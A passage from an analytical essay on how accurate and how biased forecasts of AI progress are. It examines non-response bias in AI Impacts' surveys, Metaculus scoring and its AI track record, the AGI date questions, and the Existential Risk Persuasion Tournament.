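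AI Impacts responds that people who object to questions about extinction would tend to leave when they reach them, and hardly anyone did. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. About 15% of those who looked at the questions, or roughly 490 people, left without answering any. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

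These figures rule out a mass exit by people who opened the survey, but they don't cover the more than 15,000 others who never looked at a question. The invitation did not mention risk, so its wording can't have driven away researchers who were unconcerned about it. But a researcher who thinks speculation about the future of AI is a waste of time would still have had reason to delete an email about "the future of AI progress".

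AI Impacts also checked whether people who care about AI risk had produced the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest of theirs. Nearly all AI safety researchers would choose that answer, so they can't make up much more than a tenth of the sample. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" probably didn't spend a quarter of an hour on the survey because it interested them, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%.

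This is good evidence against the idea that a motivated minority created the 5% figure, but weaker evidence about the people who did not respond. Someone can have thought little about superhuman machines because the subject never came up, or have thought about them a lot and decided that the idea was nonsense, as Dreyfus had. The check compares two groups of respondents, and people who dismiss the subject may be scarce in both.

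Some researchers certainly refuse because of their opinions. Grace knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. Even if the poll was right, the effect on the median would be small. Ten percent of non-respondents is 8.5% of everyone invited. If that 8.5% would all have answered less than 5%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. AI Impacts reports that the answer at that percentile is still 5%, because so many people gave exactly that number.

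A mild difference spread across all the non-respondents would have a larger effect. Given those percentiles, at most 45% of respondents can have answered below 5%. Since non-respondents make up 85% of the population, the true median falls below 5% if 51% of them would answer below 5%, or 53% if only 35% of respondents did. The median might then be perhaps 1% or 2%. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) acknowledges that an earlier survey by Zhang and colleagues found 2% on a similar question. So the survey is better evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously than that their median estimate is 5%.

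### Does a 15% response rate matter?

AI Impacts argues that a 15% response rate is normal or high for such a survey. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median response rate of 26%, but lower rates for long invitation lists, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers for a study published in 2025, had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts adds that O'Donovan and colleagues were not transparent about how they chose whom to invite, apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires, and do not seem to report any attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is comparing a rival's work with its own, but its points about method are specific enough to check.

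The difference in response rates has little effect on the error. If respondents expect HLMI ten years earlier than non-respondents, the formula for non-response bias gives an estimate that is 8.5 years too early at a 15% response rate and 9.6 years too early at 4%. The vague invitation and the payments matter more, because they bring in people who would otherwise not respond, and so reduce the difference in views between respondents and non-respondents.

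Self-selection may also affect newer surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That interpretation holds only if the campaigners and their sympathisers were not much more likely than their colleagues to reply.

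### Which researchers replied less often

In 2023 the organisers looked up public details of many non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Most groups replied at similar rates. The table lists three exceptions, with each group's response rate as a percentage of the overall rate.

| Group | Relative response rate | Likely effect of having too few of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 66% | Forecasts of very good and very bad outcomes slightly too high |
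| People with undergraduate degrees from Asia | 84% | HLMI dates too late, and risk estimates too low |
| Highly cited authors | 69% | Dates too early if eminent researchers are more cautious, which is uncertain |

Women who answered expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women were only about a tenth of the people invited, and they responded at 66% of the overall rate, so they made up between 6% and 7% of respondents. Raising their share to about a tenth would barely change any average.

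The lower response rate among researchers with Asian degrees matters more because it affects dates directly. In all three surveys up to 2023, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. Suppose that 40% of the people invited had Asian degrees and that their dates were 20 years earlier than everyone else's. If they responded at 84% of the overall rate, they would make up 33.6% of respondents, and the average date would be 1.3 years too late. Critics worry about the opposite error, that the average date is too early.

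Highly cited authors are the hardest case because one could argue either that they know the field best or that they have the most invested in older methods. If they expect AI later than their colleagues do, a survey that includes too few of them will give dates that are too early. Müller and Bostrom's results don't show this pattern, since the most-cited authors and the ordinary members of the Greek AI association both gave a median of 2050.

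Organisers can reweight a sample to correct such imbalances, but only for traits they can look up, which do not include whether a researcher considers high-level machine intelligence a silly idea.

The demographic checks also don't cover people outside the surveyed population. AI Impacts argued earlier that people who choose AI as a career would be expected to lean towards early dates, and this applies to researchers who publish at NeurIPS. People who build models at companies but don't publish are never invited, however much they know.

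### How the task forecasts fared

Besides HLMI, respondents predicted when specific tasks would be feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. The 2023 list had 39 tasks. Each respondent was asked about four, and each task drew about 250 estimates. Enough time has now passed to check many of these forecasts.

| Task | Year of even odds | Outcome |
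| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 (2016 survey) | Robots could not do it by then |
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 (2016 survey) | Arrived about a year early |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 (2016 survey), 2027 (2022 survey), 2025 (2023 survey) | Arrived by early 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 (2016 survey) | Arrived by early 2023 |
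| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 (2023 survey) | Arrived by 2026 |
| Win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 (2016 survey) | Arrived more than 20 years early |

The 2016 forecasts for language and code were fairly accurate. AI could write school essays about three years earlier than forecast, and simple programs one or two years earlier. The 2022 respondents did worse, although they had six more years of evidence. They answered between June and August 2022, when programmers could already subscribe to GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. ChatGPT came out that November and could write both school essays and simple programs, years before those respondents expected either.

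The forecasts had moved in the wrong direction. Grace and colleagues found that, of the 18 tasks AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Some of this was a reasonable response to disappointing progress on tasks such as laundry, but respondents seem to have also pushed back the dates for tasks where progress was about to be fast. They were more discriminating about occupations. After 2016, the dates for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers moved later, while the date for AI researchers, whose work needs no robot, moved earlier.

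Some respondents may have read the tasks strictly. The Python question assumed the system had only a specification of the problem and some worked examples, and a careful reader could doubt that Copilot met those conditions. AI Impacts also kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not AI had already done it, and respondents may reasonably have assumed that AI had not yet done the tasks on a list of future milestones. Both effects would make the survey's dates later than respondents actually believed.

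The largest errors are in mathematics. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median date in the December 2024 survey for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054. But *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) records that an Anthropic employee working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

However, a list of early arrivals can mislead. If a group's forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the tasks should arrive before their 50% dates and half after. But in 2026, a task forecast for 2050 can count as an error only if it has arrived early. If it is going to arrive late, nobody will know for decades. Counting every early arrival therefore makes any group look too pessimistic. A fairer test uses only tasks whose forecast dates have passed. In the table, those are laundry, translation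 and Python, and two of the three arrived early. This is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are generally too late than the Putnam and the Riemann hypothesis seem to provide, though an error of more than 20 years is hard to attribute to bad luck.

### Why a broad population can be late

These forecasts were too late for language, code and mathematics. Selection should have made them too early if people who enter AI are optimists by temperament and optimists are also more likely to answer a survey about its future. Some other factor must therefore have outweighed any optimism that selection added.

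The most likely explanation is that many respondents lacked relevant information. AI Impacts assigned tasks at random, so a specialist in computer vision might have had to predict when AI would write history essays. The average answer about essays came mostly from people who did not work on language models, and in mid-2022 relatively few researchers had followed how fast those models improved as companies made them bigger. Inviting the whole field avoids the bias of a small enthusiastic group, but it gives the best-informed people less influence on the average. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

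Respondents also did not seem to make full use of what they had seen themselves. In 2023, 60% said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar majorities. Grace and colleagues also asked how much of the distance to human-level performance each person's area had covered during that time. Projecting forward at a constant rate, which ignores the acceleration most reported, gave a median of 19 more years to reach it. The same population's direct forecasts were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation of labour.

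The surveys' late forecasts make them less useful as a neutral baseline for measuring how biased enthusiasts are. In the MIRI collection, the AGI researchers' median was 18 years earlier than the wider field's. If the wider field's median was 10 years too late, the AGI researchers' median was 8 years too early rather than 18.

But errors on single tasks may not carry over to HLMI. Machines reach HLMI only when they can do even the hardest task. The 2023 list of tasks included installing the electrical wiring in a house, which respondents expected to take much longer than most of the others. A group could predict dates that are years too late for essays, code and theorems and still predict HLMI too early, if it underestimates how long robots will take to do such work.

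## Metaculus and its record on AI questions

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey and often asks them about tasks outside their specialty. On Metaculus, anyone can sign up, users forecast only the questions that interest them, and the site scores their forecasts once the outcome is clear. Its users are even more self-selected than survey respondents, but many of their forecasts about AI have resolved, so outsiders can check how accurate this kind of group is.

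### How the site combines forecasts

Metaculus users give a probability on yes-or-no questions and spread probability over possible answers on questions about a number or a date. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes. The site's headline figure, the Community Prediction, is the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. According to Metaculus, it responds to big changes of opinion, while outliers have little effect on it.

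Metaculus illustrates the calculation with an example that also shows how a forecast can change just because people join or leave. Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar then joins with 20%, and the median falls to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. One arrival hardly matters among hundreds of users, but Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so people who come back often have more influence than people who answered years ago.

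Until November 2024 the site maintained a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records. Studies of the site's accuracy differ in which of the two figures they score.

### Who takes part

Little public information exists about Metaculus' users. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* compares them to Wikipedia editors, who contribute because they enjoy it. Some Metaculus tournaments do pay cash prizes. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, ChristianWilliams invited readers to take Metaculus' "first user survey in nearly three years". The results don't seem to be public, and a survey advertised on that forum would probably overrepresent users interested in AI safety.

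Metaculus has links to AI safety and effective altruism. It lists AI and effective altruism among its six main focus areas. One of its two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. Any user can propose a question, but Metaculus' moderators decide which ones to publish, and its staff launch many themselves. The site credits one of its best-known questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), to a user called Anthony, who is presumably Aguirre. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, commissioned a tournament of 111 AI questions from the site (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

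People who worry about AI have therefore had a lot of influence over which AI questions appear on Metaculus. This affects which parts of the subject have a track record, though it doesn't bias the answer to any particular question.

Users then choose which of the published questions to forecast. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed about 1,900 forecasters on when AGI would arrive, 168 on whether humans would be extinct five years after that, and 17 on what world income per person would be at that point, counting digital people. Metaculus notes that individual biases balance out only if the whole group doesn't share them. The 17 people who chose the income question may not be typical even of Metaculus users.

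### Scoring forecasts of numbers and dates

The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions. For questions about a number or a date, Metaculus has used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It rescales the allowed range to run from 0 to 1 and computes

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − I(x))² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is x or less, and I(x) is 1 if the answer really was x or less and 0 otherwise. Every forecast of a number implies many yes-or-no forecasts, such as the chance that the number is below 10, below 11 and so on. The CRPS is the average Brier score of all of them, so lower is better.

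A forecaster who puts all their probability on one value gets a CRPS equal to the distance between that value and the truth, so missing by a tenth of the range scores 0.1. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range scores 0.083 if the answer is in the middle and 0.333 if it is at either end.

The other common measure is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the true value. Higher scores are better, and a forecast spread evenly over the rescaled range has a density of 1 and so scores 0. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the CRPS does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site adds a constant density of 0.01 to every forecast to prevent extreme scores. Without it, a user who ruled out the true value would score minus infinity.

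### Four analyses of the AI questions

| Published | Resolved questions | Forecast scored | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2021 | 64 of several types | A quarter of the way through each question | Too narrow, with a slight lean towards expecting too much progress |
| March 2023 | 33 yes-or-no questions in one category | Community Prediction, averaged over each question's life | Brier score of 0.237 |
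| May 2023 | 64 yes-or-no and 88 continuous | Both site figures, averaged over each question's life | Community Brier score of 0.207 and CRPS of 0.096 |
| June 2023 | 69 from the tournament | Metaculus Prediction when each question closed | Too low on benchmarks, too high on computing power and numbers of papers |

The first analysis, in July 2021, started from all 259 questions that Metaculus had categorised as being about AI. It used the forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, because the answer is often obvious by the end. According to Open Philanthropy's later analysis, it found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

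That evidence came from 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date less than a year away. The median forecasts implied that about 17 of the 41 would happen, and 11 did. If the forecast probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been 2.5%. But AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, so the true probability is higher. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.203. Giving every development a 27% chance, about the share that happened, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196, but forecasters couldn't have known that share in advance.

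Forecasts on numeric questions did not lean toward faster or slower progress. Of 16 such questions with a clear direction, 8 resolved faster than forecast and 8 slower. But users were overconfident in both directions, as only 2 of the 16 answers fell within the middle half of the forecast range, where about 8 should have been. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of 2 or fewer would have been about 0.2%.

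That fits Van den Steen's model, but some of the surprises had more ordinary causes. One forecast was wrong because Bitcoin miners drove up the price of graphics chips. Some forecasts of test scores were too high because nobody seemed to have tried to beat the record.

A later post, from March 2023, reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the Community Prediction on AI questions, compared with 0.126 across all the site's topics. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25, so the post concluded that the community had performed close to randomly on AI. The Metaculus Prediction did much better on AI questions, scoring 0.168.

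In May 2023, three Metaculus staff members replied that the post had used only a small subset of the AI questions. They collected resolved questions from all four of the site's AI categories. The yes-or-no questions had 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and the rest had 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users. The Community Prediction's Brier score improved to 0.207, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

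They also argued that a score near 0.25 doesn't mean forecasters know nothing. Someone who correctly gives each of many events a 40% chance will score 0.24 on average. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than 0.207 on average on events whose probability lies between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation of the 64 questions, forecasts that were perfectly calibrated by construction scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

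This is a good answer to the claim that the forecasts were worthless, but it doesn't explain why the site did so much worse on AI than on other topics. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder, which is plausible but difficult to distinguish from its users being worse at them. Beating 0.25 is also fairly easy. In the category that the March post examined, about 36.5% of outcomes were positive, so forecasting 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232.

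The results for numbers and dates look better. The Community Prediction's CRPS was 0.096, a 44% improvement on the 0.172 scored by an even spread over the allowed range. The improvement for yes-or-no questions was 17%. However, an even spread is easy to beat if the question writer allowed a range that includes values nobody expects. A staff member wrote in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst.

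**June 2023.** Open Philanthropy's analysis of its tournament is the most useful of the four for studying selection, because it tested for a bias towards fast or slow progress in different kinds of forecast. The 111 questions looked from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 had resolved. For each resolved question, the analysis found where the true value fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, true values should be spread evenly across the distribution.

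Across all the questions, Metaculus forecasts were about as likely to be too high as too low. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough that it could have been chance.

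These results could mean that AI was improving faster on tests than volunteers expected, while attracting less attention and having less economic effect than they expected. Javier Prieto, who wrote the analysis and presents its conclusions as his own, not Open Philanthropy's, doubts whether some of the other measures are informative about AI. The computing questions included the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

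The forecasts were not very accurate, despite prize money. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on the site. This means the tournament's forecasts typically gave the true value about twice the probability density that an even spread would, while forecasts across the site gave it nearly nine times. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tournament, because many of its questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Still, the errors were large. When forecasters overestimated a value, it was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of their distribution than between there and the median.

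Prieto compared this with an earlier set of questions that a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had answered in late 2019 and early 2020. If concern about AI makes people expect progress too soon, this group should have done so. Their forecasts on 34 resolved questions showed no sign of bias in either direction, and their average log score on the 11 continuous ones was 1.766. This is evidence against a large bias among the safety experts on near-term questions. It can't show that they were better forecasters, because the two groups answered different questions and 11 is a small sample.

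### Why the results differ

The two Brier scores from 2023 differ because one covers a single category and the other covers four. The timing of a forecast also affects its score, since most forecasts improve as the answer becomes clearer. For all topics up to March 2023, the Community Prediction scored 0.126 when averaged over each question's life and about 0.092 just before resolution. A study can therefore make the site look more or less accurate on the same questions by choosing when to score the forecasts.

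The disagreement about bias has more to do with what forecasters were predicting. The 2021 analysis found that they were too optimistic about whether particular things would happen within months, and these can fail to happen because nobody tries. In the tournament, forecasters predicted the best benchmark score, which many research groups compete to raise. The same community can therefore overestimate the chance of particular events and still underestimate benchmark scores.

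Metaculus's AI forecasts were more consistently overconfident than optimistic. They were too high on some measures but too low on benchmarks, which measure AI's abilities most directly. If Metaculus had attracted people who simply expect too much of AI, its forecasts should have been too high on nearly everything.

### Questions that resolve early

Metaculus' questions about when something will happen have so far resolved only where the event happened early, which is also the problem with the AI Impacts task forecasts.

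Suppose 100 such questions open on the same day and each event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 20 years. Forecasters who know this correctly give every event a median of 10 years. Five years later, about 25 of the events have happened, on average 7.5 years before their median dates. Someone who scored only these 25 would conclude that the forecasters had badly underestimated progress.

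Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have the same problem. Suppose that forecasters correctly give 200 events a 40% chance each. The deadline has passed for 100 of them, and 40 of those happened. The other 100 have a ten-year deadline, and four years have gone by. If events happen at a steady rate, 16 of these have happened, and none can have resolved as no because the deadline hasn't passed. Of the resolved questions, 56 are about events that happened and 60 are about events that didn't, so events with a 40% forecast seem to happen 48% of the time.

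Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, tested this with 100,000 simulated events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one. Even this forecaster's probabilities looked too low until every deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 435,259 forecasts that 12,795 Metaculus users had made on 2,018 events, using data from August 2024. Only 35 of those events had already happened but had deadlines still in the future. Including them raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

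One remedy Lehmann suggests is to leave out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if the event has already happened. Metaculus makes such an adjustment in its public track record. This can mean throwing away good data or waiting decades for a deadline to pass. He prefers to ask forecasters for a probability distribution over time. Anyone can then read off the chance they gave to the event happening by today, and score it whether or not the event has happened.

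The 2021 analysis did something similar. Of its 41 questions about dates, 7 had resolved, 6 of them before their median forecast, which makes the users look far too pessimistic. But users had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis. Their forecasts implied that at least 5.75 of these would resolve on average, and only 4 had. Including the unresolved questions removed the apparent pessimism and even showed a slight sign of optimism.

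### The record since 2023

None of these analyses covers forecasts for 2024 to 2026, when AI progress was fastest, and Metaculus does not seem to have published a comparable score for its AI questions since. *Less Noise, More Truth* says that the Community Prediction beat 97.7% of entrants in a large forecasting contest in 2024 and is well calibrated overall. Those claims cover all kinds of topics, and the site had already done much worse on AI than on others.

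Todd compared AI forecasts by several other groups with what had happened by October 2026. Nearly all of the forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks, as Metaculus's did in the tournament. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue, whereas the tournament's forecasters slightly overestimated economic measures. It is reasonable to guess that Metaculus users underestimated benchmark progress again after 2023, but nobody seems to have checked.

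### The two AGI questions

The site's most widely quoted AI forecasts are for two dates. The question on "weakly general" AI opened in January 2020, and Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its terms. A single system must be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what pronouns refer to;
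- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing in the game. A typical college-educated person can do all this.

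The second question, which opened in August 2020, sets harder requirements for the AI system. A copy of it on the betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, specifies a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and participants can exchange text, images and audio. The system must also do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and have the robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car.

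Current models easily handle the pronouns and the exam mathematics, but the rest of the weak definition is harder to meet. A trader in a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. A model trained on much of the public web has also probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it might fail on a technicality. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly say they have one. AI companies have little reason to do either for an old Atari game, so the forecast partly depends on whether anyone chooses to.

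The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the median forecast date for weak AGI had moved about 25 years earlier since early 2020. For the harder question, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the 2020 median forecast as 50 years away.

| When, and who reported it | Weak AGI | AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, The Decoder and 80,000 Hours | About 2051 | About 2070 |
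| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023, The Decoder | January 2026 | – |
| Winter 2024–25, Metaculus | December 2026 | – |
| Early 2025, Metaculus | – | April 2030 |
| Summer 2025, Metaculus | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025, Metaculus | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026, Metaculus | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026, Metaculus | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026, Metaculus | – | April 2030 |

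Both questions were still open in these latest figures. Because users give a distribution over time, one can already score some of the old forecasts with Lehmann's method. In 2023 users gave the weak AGI question a 50% chance of resolving by January 2026, and in early 2025 they gave the harder question a 25% chance of resolving by October 2026. Neither had resolved by those dates. Both forecasts erred toward early dates, but neither miss is surprising at those probabilities.

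The site's scoring rules give users little reason to be careful with these two questions. When a question resolves early, Metaculus scores the remaining time until its planned closing date as zero. The question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve early only as yes, so without this rule users could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later. But the weak-AGI question is scheduled to close in 2200. If it resolves in September 2027, forecasts can earn points for only about 4% of its planned duration. The best possible score on a continuous question is 183 points, so even a perfect forecaster would get about 8.

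Lehmann mentions another problem, from forthcoming work with Hoga. Forecasters who put more probability on early dates get better scores sooner if the event happens early. Impatient forecasters therefore have a reason to give earlier dates than they expect. The effect could be small for AGI because so few points are at stake.

### Did users learn, or did the users change?

Metaculus users started out with long timelines. In 2020 their median forecast for AGI was about 2070, later than the 2061 that published AI researchers gave for HLMI in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, even though HLMI is a more demanding target. So a belief that AGI was close did not draw people to Metaculus in 2020.

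The median had fallen to 2040 by the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and about a year before the AI Impacts survey recorded its 13-year shift. Metaculus users had moved before the wider field, and in the same direction. They may have moved early because the site attracts people who follow the evidence closely, or because excitement about AI brought in new users with short timelines. The medians alone can't show which happened.

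The forecasts for weak AGI from the winter of 2024–25 to mid-2026 look less impressive. The median date moved from December 2026 to June 2028, so the event stayed about two years away. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because each month that passes without the event rules out the earliest dates, and if the chance per month stays constant, the expected wait does too.

The number of forecasters gives a rough idea of how much newcomers could have affected the median. The number on the AGI question rose from 1,499 in early 2025 to about 1,800 in October, while the median forecast shifted to a date three years later. If all forecasts had equal weight and all 300 or so newcomers had given dates later than the old median, the new median would have been at about the 60th percentile of the earlier forecasts. If users' dates were spread out like the combined forecast, that would be around 2033, close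 to the actual new median. So newcomers could account for the whole change only if practically all of them expected AGI later than the old median date. More likely, many existing users changed their forecasts to later dates.

Newcomers explain even less of the change in late 2026. The median moved from February 2033 to April 2030 while the number of forecasters stayed at about 1,900, so probably no more than 100 people had joined. News about AI progress is a more likely cause. Users listed *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post of 10 November by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), among the things bringing AGI closer. The post responded to an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and forecast that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. If such news is right, users who update on it are learning. But many of them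 may be relying on the same few sources, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence that the forecast is accurate.

However, the count of forecasters doesn't track changes in who is active, because it includes people who gave a date years ago and haven't returned. The median gives more weight to recent forecasts, so if users with short timelines check the question more often than others, it will move earlier even if nobody joins or changes their mind.

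One would have to follow the same people over time to tell how much of the change in the overall median came from learning and how much from changes in who was forecasting. The closer the shift among people who forecast in both 2022 and 2026 is to the shift in the overall median, the more of the change came from learning. Metaculus has the timestamped forecasts needed for this comparison, but it doesn't seem to have published one.

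## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Metaculus users pick their own questions, which makes it hard to compare them with people who came to AI in other ways. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to two groups selected differently. The domain experts studied threats to humanity, and many had presumably chosen that work because the threats worried them. The superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and paid participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

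The organisers' summaries give the same total of 169 participants but different numbers of superforecasters and experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while another summary gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second split is probably right because it matches the dropout rates that readers of the full report cite, 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Of the 111 people who finished, 72 were superforecasters and 39 were experts, so the first split would make the rates 10% and 56%.

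### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers combined these teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them.

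Everyone had to answer the questions about human extinction and other catastrophes. The organisers also gave each person a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and anyone could answer more.

For the shorter-run questions, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a scoring rule that rewards people for stating the probabilities they really believe. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay participants, so for the long-run questions the organisers also asked them to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest. Karger and his collaborators had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions. People paid to match superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. The main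 risk estimates, however, are based on participants' own beliefs, for which they received no reward. Participants also voted on which teammates had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

### Who took part

The organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, climate change, biological threats or nuclear weapons, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. They also advertised on a forum for effective altruists. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts. Karger called the result "a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months forecasting. He would have preferred to start from a defined population, as AI Impacts does.

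According to a reader of the announcement who quoted the full report, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. This limits how far effective altruists could have moved the experts' median. If every expert who had attended a meetup gave an estimate above the median, the median of the remaining 58% would be at the 29th percentile of all the experts' answers. That could still be much lower than the overall median, because estimates of AI risk vary widely. The share who had attended a meetup may also have been higher than 42% among the AI experts alone.

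The superforecasters were self-selected too. Three told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and, in his paraphrase, they would rather do crossword puzzles. Those who joined may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger thought the experts who joined might be less worried than their colleagues, since the most worried might choose to work on reducing the risks instead of forecasting for 50 hours.

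He wasn't very concerned about this, because the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys. But those surveys also relied on volunteers, so they could have the same bias. One reader of the announcement argued that the bias among experts ran the other way, because joining a long forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an academic. The academics who joined may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that AI could end humanity this century. The high dropout rate among experts fits this explanation, but it also fits Karger's, since busy people would drop out too.

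### The gap over long-run risk

The table gives each group's final estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The expert figures for each cause come from specialists in that subject, while the totals come from all the experts.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
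| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | About 0.004% | About 0.004% |

Experts and superforecasters agreed about natural causes, and gave almost the same answer on asteroids, where past impacts provide a frequency to start from. This counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might give higher numbers for everything because they handle small probabilities badly. The groups differed about AI and nuclear extinction, where there is no such record and people have to rely more on theory and temperament.

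Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, which may reflect temperament. Karger suggested that some people see the world as more fragile than others do. That view could lead them to study extinction, in which case the field would attract people already inclined to give high estimates. But he also pointed out that someone who expects AI to make weapons and pathogens more dangerous would have good reason to give high estimates for all three.

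Estimates of such small probabilities may be unreliable. The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the two groups in the tournament. They then showed the same people the true probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained, perhaps to say that extinction was very unlikely.

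An employee of the institute argued that this effect would be weaker in the tournament, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but as of 2024 nobody had repeated the test on either group. Part of the eightfold gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% could exist because the two groups turn "unlikely" into a number differently.

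### Smaller disagreements about AI progress

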